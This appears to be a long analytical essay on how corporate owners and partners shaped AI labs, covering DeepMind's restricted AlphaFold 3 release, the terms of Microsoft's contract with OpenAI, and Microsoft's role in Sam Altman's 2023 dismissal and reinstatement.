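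AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs, which makes it much more useful to a drug company. This time *Nature* published the paper without the code. Scientists could use the system only through a website, which limited how many predictions they could run each day and barred commercial use. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 in its drug design, and had signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that January.

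Hundreds of scientists protested that they could not check or build on the result. DeepMind released the code six months later, in November 2024, but only for non-commercial use, and academics had to apply for access to the trained model. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science work, had told *Nature*'s reporters in May that DeepMind needed to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

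Kohli's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a commercial interest inside Alphabet changed what DeepMind released. The race to build language models does not explain the change, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a competing system for predicting protein structures. But blaming Google alone would be too simple, because Isomorphic is Hassabis's company as well as Alphabet's, and he told staff in 2026 that he had always thought AI's most important use should be to improve human health. An independent DeepMind with its own drug business might have withheld the code for the same reason.

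The restriction also did less damage than the protesters feared. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers elsewhere have since reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold's work.

### What happened to the scientists

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Over the previous year the lab had moved most of the original paper's authors to other work. DeepMind confirmed that some had gone to projects based on Gemini and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Isomorphic took several more.

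PYMNTS reported in *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* that almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Zeki's figure is much higher, at 13 of 29. PYMNTS and Zeki may have counted different authors, or only one of them may have counted a move to Isomorphic as leaving.

*Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) presented the news as part of Google's focus on Gemini. "Shuts down" is too strong, because the database and the prediction website are still available. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the competition that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, was not surprised that the team had broken up. DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and passed it, so in his view it was natural to look for another problem.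 Many problems remain, such as how proteins change shape as they work, but a lab doesn't have to keep a team together just because its first project went well.

Early in 2026 John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and had shared the Nobel Prize for its work, joined "Code Strike" with his colleague Jonas Adler. Google had set up the group to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report. Jumper announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler soon followed. Jumper may have asked to work on coding, since he then joined a company well known for it. Even so, DeepMind had put a Nobel-winning scientist to work on closing a gap in its product.

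Kohli acknowledged that the lab had changed its strategy. For nine years, he said, it had organised its science around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. It now puts more effort into systems that use Gemini to help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work.

That strategy has produced scientific results. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose and improve algorithms. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than any known method, and a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. DeepMind also still builds specialised models in the older style, such as AlphaGenome, released the following month, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. According to Zeki, DeepMind has been gaining expertise in machine learning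 for science and in robotics while losing specialists in language models.

Google still funds science, but a project like AlphaEvolve is easier to defend inside the company because the same system can help mathematicians and cut Google's costs. A researcher who wants to spend five years on a problem where Gemini is no help probably has a harder time justifying it than the AlphaFold team did in 2018.

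### Pressure from Google or from competitors

OpenAI's behaviour is the best reason to doubt that Google's ownership made DeepMind secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. Anthropic has not published the size of its Claude models either. These labs had different investors and legal structures but adopted much the same policy on their language models. DeepMind's six-month delay, which became public two years after GPT-4's release, is mild by comparison.

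Google's history also suggests that competition, rather than ownership, led to the new rules. Google already owned both labs when Brain published the transformer and when DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Its ownership had not changed by 2025, but by then competitors had shown how much money they could make from published research.

Competition also seems to have changed how companies organise scientific work. 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AlphaFold story, argues that many technology companies, including ByteDance, are changing the role of their AI-for-science teams as they allocate scarce compute and talent. If companies with different owners are making similar choices, Google's preferences can explain only part of what happened at DeepMind.

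The case for Google's influence is stronger where its interests differ from those of a lab that only wants to build the best model. Selling scarce chips to Anthropic is the clearest example, and attention to search traffic may be another. Because Google owned it, DeepMind also could not choose to stay smaller and work only on science.

Dean is now trying something similar. He left Google in August 2026 with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation that aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor and will supply it with cloud services.

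## Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI had the same basic form as Google's deal with Dean's new company, with one large company as both investor and cloud provider. Because Microsoft did not own OpenAI, it had to write whatever it wanted from the lab into a contract.

Microsoft and OpenAI kept most of their original contract secret, but many of its terms became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich its leaders and Microsoft. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claims, so the emails among them may make Microsoft look more demanding than a complete record would.

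### Why the nonprofit created a capped-profit company

In August 2017 an OpenAI system beat an elite human player at a video game. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that the win convinced the founders they would "need a big computer" to get any further, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). They began to discuss for-profit structures that could pay for one. Elon Musk did not object to the idea but wanted control and most of the profits. The others refused, and he left the board in early 2018.

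Donations were not going to cover OpenAI's costs. Its founding donors had pledged $1 billion, but tax records show that the nonprofit received only a fraction of it, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Its computing costs had reached tens of millions of dollars, and Sutskever alone earned $1.9 million a year.

OpenAI had also tried to get more compute without selling a stake. In 2016 it moved from Amazon's cloud to Azure in return for a $50 million donation of computing over three years, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. When it asked for much more in 2017, Microsoft's cloud executives turned it down because of the cost. One of them, Jason Zander, wrote that he wanted the publicity but would not "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI took that project to Google. A cloud provider with no claim on OpenAI's future profits had little reason to subsidise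 computing on the scale OpenAI wanted.

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under its control. OpenAI (2019) said that no existing legal structure suited both its mission and its need for capital, and it called the new company "capped-profit". Each investor negotiated a limit on its total return, and anything above that limit belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

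Investors and employees also signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft does not seem to have helped design the structure. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that he first heard of it in 2018 over dinner with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was then raising $500 million from other investors. Scott found it "surprising and interesting", according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. Microsoft was still far from committing any money.

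### What Microsoft paid and why

In June 2019, Scott and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the first $1 billion. Scott told the directors that Google had pulled ahead with its own system for training AI, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of data centres to build.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thought the company should develop the technology itself. Chief executive Satya Nadella and Scott disagreed because they considered OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. Microsoft's money therefore probably did not set the direction of OpenAI's research, though it did affect its scale. Within six months the companies had built a supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

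| Round | Microsoft's commitment | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion | Exclusive cloud supply, a licence to OpenAI's technology and approval rights over major decisions |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | The companies did not disclose it until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | Up to $10 billion | A large share of OpenAI's future profits until Microsoft recovered its money |

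OpenAI was willing to give ground in its 2021 negotiations with Microsoft. In February, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He may have been flattering a partner he needed, but a chief executive with several willing funders would be unlikely to offer the other side better terms.

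OpenAI received much of the $10 billion as cloud computing rather than cash, according to TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud*, which cites the news site Semafor. This is the circular spending that the FTC staff described.

### Cloud exclusivity

Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In an email that July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the return on Microsoft's investment, which was capped.

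The arrangement also made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's success, because Microsoft's own AI teams had to give up computing capacity to a company it did not control. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire's account of his testimony, because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

OpenAI could not rent from another cloud provider when Azure ran short of capacity. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. If OpenAI had been free to use Amazon or Google, it might have served some of those people, although chips were scarce at every provider that year.

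### The licence and the approval rights

Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it. The licence was nominally exclusive, but OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, so the exclusivity mainly shut out other companies such as Amazon and Google. Microsoft and OpenAI could therefore sell the same models to the same customers.

Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. In a 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its early personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM. To avoid IBM's fate, Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, a number that could later rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees.

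According to Redmondmag (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, Nadella told the jury that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not tell OpenAI what to build. However, an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the capital. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so OpenAI needed its consent for all of these decisions.

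Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that the company had never refused a request from OpenAI. This counts in Microsoft's favour, but OpenAI may have asked only for changes it expected Microsoft to accept.

### Revenue sharing in both directions

Each company also paid the other a share of certain sales. OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft 20%, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. The companies ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI in April 2026.

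A company owes a revenue share even when it is losing money. OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $1 billion for 2024, and 20% of that would be $200 million. The payments originally had no upper limit, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Microsoft therefore benefited from OpenAI's growth long before there were profits to divide. A revenue share also gives a partner a reason to prefer products that sell quickly, even unprofitable ones.

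### The order in which profits were to be paid

In a simple example of a return cap, an investor puts in $10 million and collects all the profits that the company pays out until the investor reaches its cap. After that, the nonprofit collects everything. The $10 million figure is illustrative and does not come from the contract.

| Total profit paid out so far | Investor, with a cap of 7 times | Nonprofit, with a cap of 7 times | Nonprofit, with a cap of 100 times |
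|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| $70 million | $70 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | $70 million | $30 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $70 million | $930 million | $0 |

If investors put in $10 million and their returns are capped at 7 times that amount, the nonprofit receives all the profit left after the company has paid them $70 million. A cap of 100 times raises that threshold to $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the structure. The cap benefits the nonprofit only if the company becomes extremely profitable, and a high cap can delay the nonprofit's income for decades.

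According to documents described by Kahn, OpenAI's first investors would recover their original money before anyone else received a payout. Microsoft would then take 75% of the profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion in profit. Other investors and employees would receive another 49% until they had made about $150 billion. The remaining 2% would presumably go to the nonprofit. When an investor reached its cap, its share would also pass to the nonprofit.

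On these terms, OpenAI would have had to earn about $205 billion in profit before the nonprofit took over Microsoft's share. That is more than twice Microsoft's own pretax profit in the year before the 2023 deal. By that point, a 2% share would have brought the nonprofit roughly $4 billion.

Microsoft's cap was also going to rise. According to California Insider, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board shows that the $92 billion cap would increase with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years. In the first year, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft more than $18 billion to stop the outstanding amount from growing. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, and it also had enormous expenses to cover. Unless OpenAI's profits grew very quickly, the nonprofit would have moved further from its payout every year.

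Hood doubted the cap from the start. In July 2019 she noted that it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Nadella argued in court that the investment might just as easily have returned nothing. That was a fair description of the risk in 2019, but by January 2023 ChatGPT was already a success, and OpenAI still accepted a cap that would grow faster than most companies' profits.

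### The AGI clause

Microsoft's rights were also supposed to end if OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI (2019) wrote when it announced the partnership in July 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The nonprofit's board could declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have no right to later models. This resembled an earlier idea of the founders, who had talked about a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once someone had "figured out" AGI, according to Musk's testimony as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

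OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would struggle to apply that definition, because it doesn't specify how to measure the work or what share of it counts as "most". *Pathways to AGI*, a 2026 paper by Fletcher and Khan, notes that Musk claimed in legal filings that GPT-4 already qualified. If a court had agreed, Microsoft might have lost its right to a model it was already using in its search engine.

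The clause's vagueness gave OpenAI some bargaining power. Its board alone could end Microsoft's access to new models, perhaps just as they became most valuable, so Microsoft had reason to keep the board content. The clause also let OpenAI tell its staff and the public that no investor would own AGI. But the threat was hard to carry out, because declaring AGI would have antagonised Microsoft, which supplied nearly all of OpenAI's compute and was the only company that could run the new system.

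In 2023, the companies agreed on a more precise test for AGI, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

Microsoft gained most from this change. OpenAI's board could no longer cut Microsoft off early by pointing to an impressive model, because the model also had to be capable of earning Microsoft its full return. OpenAI gave up much of its leverage, but it received a $10 billion commitment the same year. It also kept some room to argue, because the test depended on what its systems could earn, and the two companies could disagree about that for years.

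The new test weakened the clause as a protection for the public. A system could outperform people at most kinds of work and still earn little, perhaps because rivals sold something similar for less. Microsoft would have kept its rights to such a system, even though the system met the Charter's definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold may reward both companies for delay and ambiguity. That seems right for Microsoft, which kept its access as long as nobody declared AGI. OpenAI's interest was less clear, because a declaration would have freed it from a partner it still needed. The companies moved the decision to an independent panel in October 2025 and dropped the clause six months later.

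### From a licence to products

OpenAI originally presented the licence as a way to avoid selling products. Its July 2019 announcement said that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". That spring, Altman had told an audience that OpenAI had "no current plans to make revenue", according to Merchant's history of the company's business model. Microsoft was supposed to handle the commercial side while OpenAI did research.

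In September 2020, Microsoft exclusively licensed GPT-3. Musk wrote that this was the opposite of open and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Notes from a Microsoft meeting the following month record a discussion of the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI. "Captured" was an exaggeration, because OpenAI could still sell access to GPT-3. But OpenAI had promised to publish its technology, and it had now given one company special rights to GPT-3.

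Microsoft soon built OpenAI's models into its own software. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, used OpenAI's Codex model, and a tool in Microsoft's Power Apps used GPT-3. Microsoft also sold the models to Azure customers such as the car dealer CarMax. On 7 February 2023, it announced it was adding ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing (Meyer 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, photo caption). Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google more than 90%, so Microsoft had a lot to gain by moving quickly.

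OpenAI's own priorities had changed by then. Mira Murati, who ran its applied AI work and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI hired more people to sell its models and built up its business with large companies.

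Murati's notes are the best evidence that Microsoft pushed OpenAI toward products. But they are second-hand, recording what Altman told his staff Microsoft wanted, and he may have cited Microsoft because he wanted more sales himself. OpenAI's costs also gave it a reason to sell products. It expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022 but to take in less than $30 million. If the $100 million was a target for that year's revenue, Microsoft invested even though OpenAI fell far short of it.

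ChatGPT appears to have been more OpenAI's initiative than Microsoft's. OpenAI's researchers started the chatbot in early 2022 to improve their language models. Early testers didn't know what to talk to it about, and OpenAI set it aside for a while before releasing it that November, almost as a last resort. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Microsoft asked for it.

In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when a paid version of ChatGPT would be ready. Altman said he hoped for the end of the month, mainly because ChatGPT was out of capacity, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was better. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February. It had already planned the subscription for its own reasons, so Nadella's messages probably made little difference to the date. Altman's question is better evidence of Microsoft's influence, because he offered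 an investor without a board seat a say in when to launch a product.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Since both companies could release products based on the same models, they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news site that summarised a New Yorker investigation.

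Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, described what had happened as "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft at first told The New York Times that it had not used GPT-4 in India. It confirmed the use only after The New Yorker published its investigation.

The India test is clearer evidence of a partner's influence than the revenue target is. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled OpenAI, but Microsoft had its own licence and search engine, so it could test a new model on the public before the people responsible for the mission knew about it. Competition with Google may explain Microsoft's hurry, but Microsoft could go ahead over OpenAI's reported objection only because OpenAI had given it the model. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing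 in February 2023, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises this attitude and argues that companies should make products safe before releasing them.

OpenAI's own managers could be just as casual about approval, so its directors might have been left uninformed about releases even without Microsoft's involvement. McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman described the release as a research preview that used existing technology. Such disputes contributed to the board's loss of confidence in him before it dismissed him in November 2023.

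### OpenAI's case for the deal

OpenAI has argued that it could not pursue its mission without this much capital. At the trial, it said it had to restructure to get the money and compute it needed to compete, according to Redmondmag. Its leaders also said they needed a for-profit arm to hire talented researchers, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Nadella said Microsoft had backed the lab when nobody else would.

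The figures support much of this. OpenAI was spending far more on compute than it earned, and Microsoft had refused to subsidise it heavily when it had no stake. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership was about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. Without a backer of that size, OpenAI would probably have trained smaller models and might have fallen behind Google, which its founders had set out to prevent.

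OpenAI had few alternatives to Microsoft, which is why it agreed to let the cap on Microsoft's profits grow by 20% a year and to let Microsoft use a new model before a safety review was complete. Its need for billions of dollars to pay for compute does not by itself account for those terms. The cap was meant to benefit OpenAI's nonprofit, which gained little from the arrangement while it waited for the profits. Nadella told the court that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world, but he acknowledged under cross-examination that he did not know of any full-time employee the nonprofit had before March 2026.

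## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Microsoft had no vote in either decision, but its executives helped Altman return and told him which new directors they would and would not accept.

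### The board's power and its reasons

The nonprofit's board had full legal control of OpenAI's for-profit company. Under the nonprofit's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting. Shareholders in an ordinary company might have voted the directors out, but OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance (Fortune, 2023). Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. The last four were a majority and could act without the other two.

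The directors were also doing what a nonprofit's board is supposed to do. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but few experts would disagree with him on this point.

The directors publicly gave one reason for dismissing Altman, writing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

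Some of the details that came out later involved Microsoft. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that its joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman had also not told the board about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

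Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told directors about her own doubts. Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The other directors asked him for a report, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra.

These complaints were mostly about Altman's honesty, but the partnership meant that the directors also had to watch Microsoft's conduct, and they depended on Altman to tell them about it.

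### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott to warn them of Altman's dismissal, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman himself, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". The board removed Brockman as a director the same day, and he resigned from the company within hours. OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers then resigned too.

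Microsoft publicly accepted the change, saying that Friday that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023), but it soon began preparing an alternative in private. Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had "one idea". By that evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had the papers ready to register a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft could fund it and support Altman "in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged this with "kk".

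On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Nadella was leading the talks between the executives, the investors and the board, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2023), and the directors were already vetting their own possible replacements. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

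That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI, so he could still work with either side (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of matching their pay and unvested equity (shares promised but not yet owned) at roughly $25 billion. That is an average of about $32 million per employee, and the total is nearly twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI.

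On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. According to early reports, more than 700 of about 750 employees signed. The final count was 745 out of 770, or 97%. Sutskever also signed the letter and wrote publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023).

The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

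### Why the board could not enforce its decision

Although the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, it could not make employees work for his successor. If nearly all of them had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to improve them.

Employees had a good financial reason to want Altman reinstated, whatever they thought of his honesty. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let staff sell some of their equity. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he came back.

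Employees also had motives other than money. Brockman and the first researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and Scott wrote of a "whole horde" of employees who had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed the letter because she was afraid that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So fewer people supported Altman than the 745 signatures suggest. Campbell's testimony also suggests that Microsoft's offer put pressure on people who did not want to accept it.

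Microsoft's job offer was stronger than one from another rich company would have been, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the machines OpenAI trained its models on. Staff who moved there could have resumed much of their work within weeks, whereas at a new company they would first have had to find chips and build a model. Microsoft was also willing to replace the equity they would lose by resigning. The threat in the letter was therefore believable, and the directors had very little time to test it.

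Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and describes no such threat. Microsoft may not have needed one, because the board had few alternatives. The board approached Anthropic about a possible merger, but Amodei declined. Even if he had agreed, Microsoft could probably have used its approval rights to block the deal.

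But Microsoft needed OpenAI too. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of its core development to the lab. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have had to pay $25 billion to rebuild something it already had access to. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Meyer judged the settlement "pretty ideal" for Microsoft, which kept its partner without having to spend the $25 billion.

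Other investors had less leverage. Thrive and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global wanted Altman back, and investors drew up a list of possible new directors. But none of them had a vote or could have given 770 people a place to continue their research. Thrive mattered more than the other two because it was leading the share sale.

The directors could have done much more to explain why they had fired Altman. They were reluctant to give their reasons even to people whose help they needed. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation. Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

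Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup". Most of the staff heard only that version. Murati had helped to document Altman's conduct and could have supported the board's account, but she worked for his return instead. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

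Sutskever told the court that the board had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The lawyers may have advised the directors to say as little as possible. That is often sensible before a lawsuit, but it would have been poor advice here because the directors needed several hundred researchers to trust them by Monday.

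The board lost because the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving easier. Without it, Altman would still have had loyal followers, and other companies would have tried to hire them. But their departure would have taken longer to arrange, and the directors could have used the time to show employees what Sutskever and Murati had collected. It's hard to say whether that would have changed many minds.

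### What the participants say about Microsoft

The former directors put most of the blame on Altman. McCauley said that OpenAI's nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Sutskever said he switched sides as "a Hail Mary" because he feared that the instability after the dismissal would destroy OpenAI. Microsoft's offer added to that instability, but in the testimony that Piedmont Exedra reports, he did not accuse Microsoft of pressuring him.

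Nadella said he had stepped in to prevent a collapse, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He testified that a mass departure "would have been bad for OpenAI, and obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar. Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. These ordinary commercial motives explain most of what Microsoft did that weekend.

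Nadella's account of how OpenAI chose its new directors is less convincing. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The text messages from Tuesday 21 November partly support him, since Altman asked whether one candidate "would be ok with you" and Nadella answered "No". But Nadella had just asked Altman who would be on the new board and whether an earlier list was "still the plan". The day before, Nadella had signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance, according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023).

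During the trial, the court released a version of the messages that includes the candidates' names, according to GeekWire. Scott's reaction to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, was "strong, strong no". Scott himself had been suggesting the investor Bing Gordon until Nadella pointed out that Gordon had ties to Amazon. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors.

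These two objections are the clearest sign of Microsoft's influence in the episode. Microsoft would have had reason to worry about a director who might pass its plans to Google or Amazon. But OpenAI was short of compute and could buy it only from Microsoft, so it might have gained from a director who knew how another cloud business worked.

Microsoft did not get everything it asked for. Its executives and Altman discussed 14 candidates, but Altman proposed the three-person board. Smith objected to Summers, whom he thought "so mercurial" that the choice was too risky. Altman also disliked the arrangement, but wrote that he wanted to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board.

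Altman's messages read as though he needed Microsoft's consent, but no document required it. He thanked Microsoft's executives afterwards and promised "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". He may just have been grateful to them for offering him a job. Rallies' *Altman Testifies on Musk Lawsuit, Reveals 2023 Ouster and Microsoft Temptation* reports that he told the court he had seriously considered taking the job, and that he defended the partnership. The site gets the month of his dismissal wrong, so its account may not be fully reliable.

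Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

### The new board and Microsoft's observer

At the end of November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board. This made it unlikely that Microsoft would again get only 10 minutes' notice of a dismissal, which had been Nadella's most obvious complaint. An observer also hears directors' concerns before they act, and some directors may speak less freely about a partner when its representative is in the room.

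Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress. Competition authorities were examining the partnership by then, which gave it another reason to leave the board. Microsoft probably lost little, because the events of November had shown that Altman would consult its executives without any formal arrangement.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's conduct and concluded in March 2024 that it "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot compare the firm's findings with Sutskever's. Altman then rejoined the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

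Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the November messages. That is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because a nonprofit looking for an experienced director could easily have thought of her on its own.

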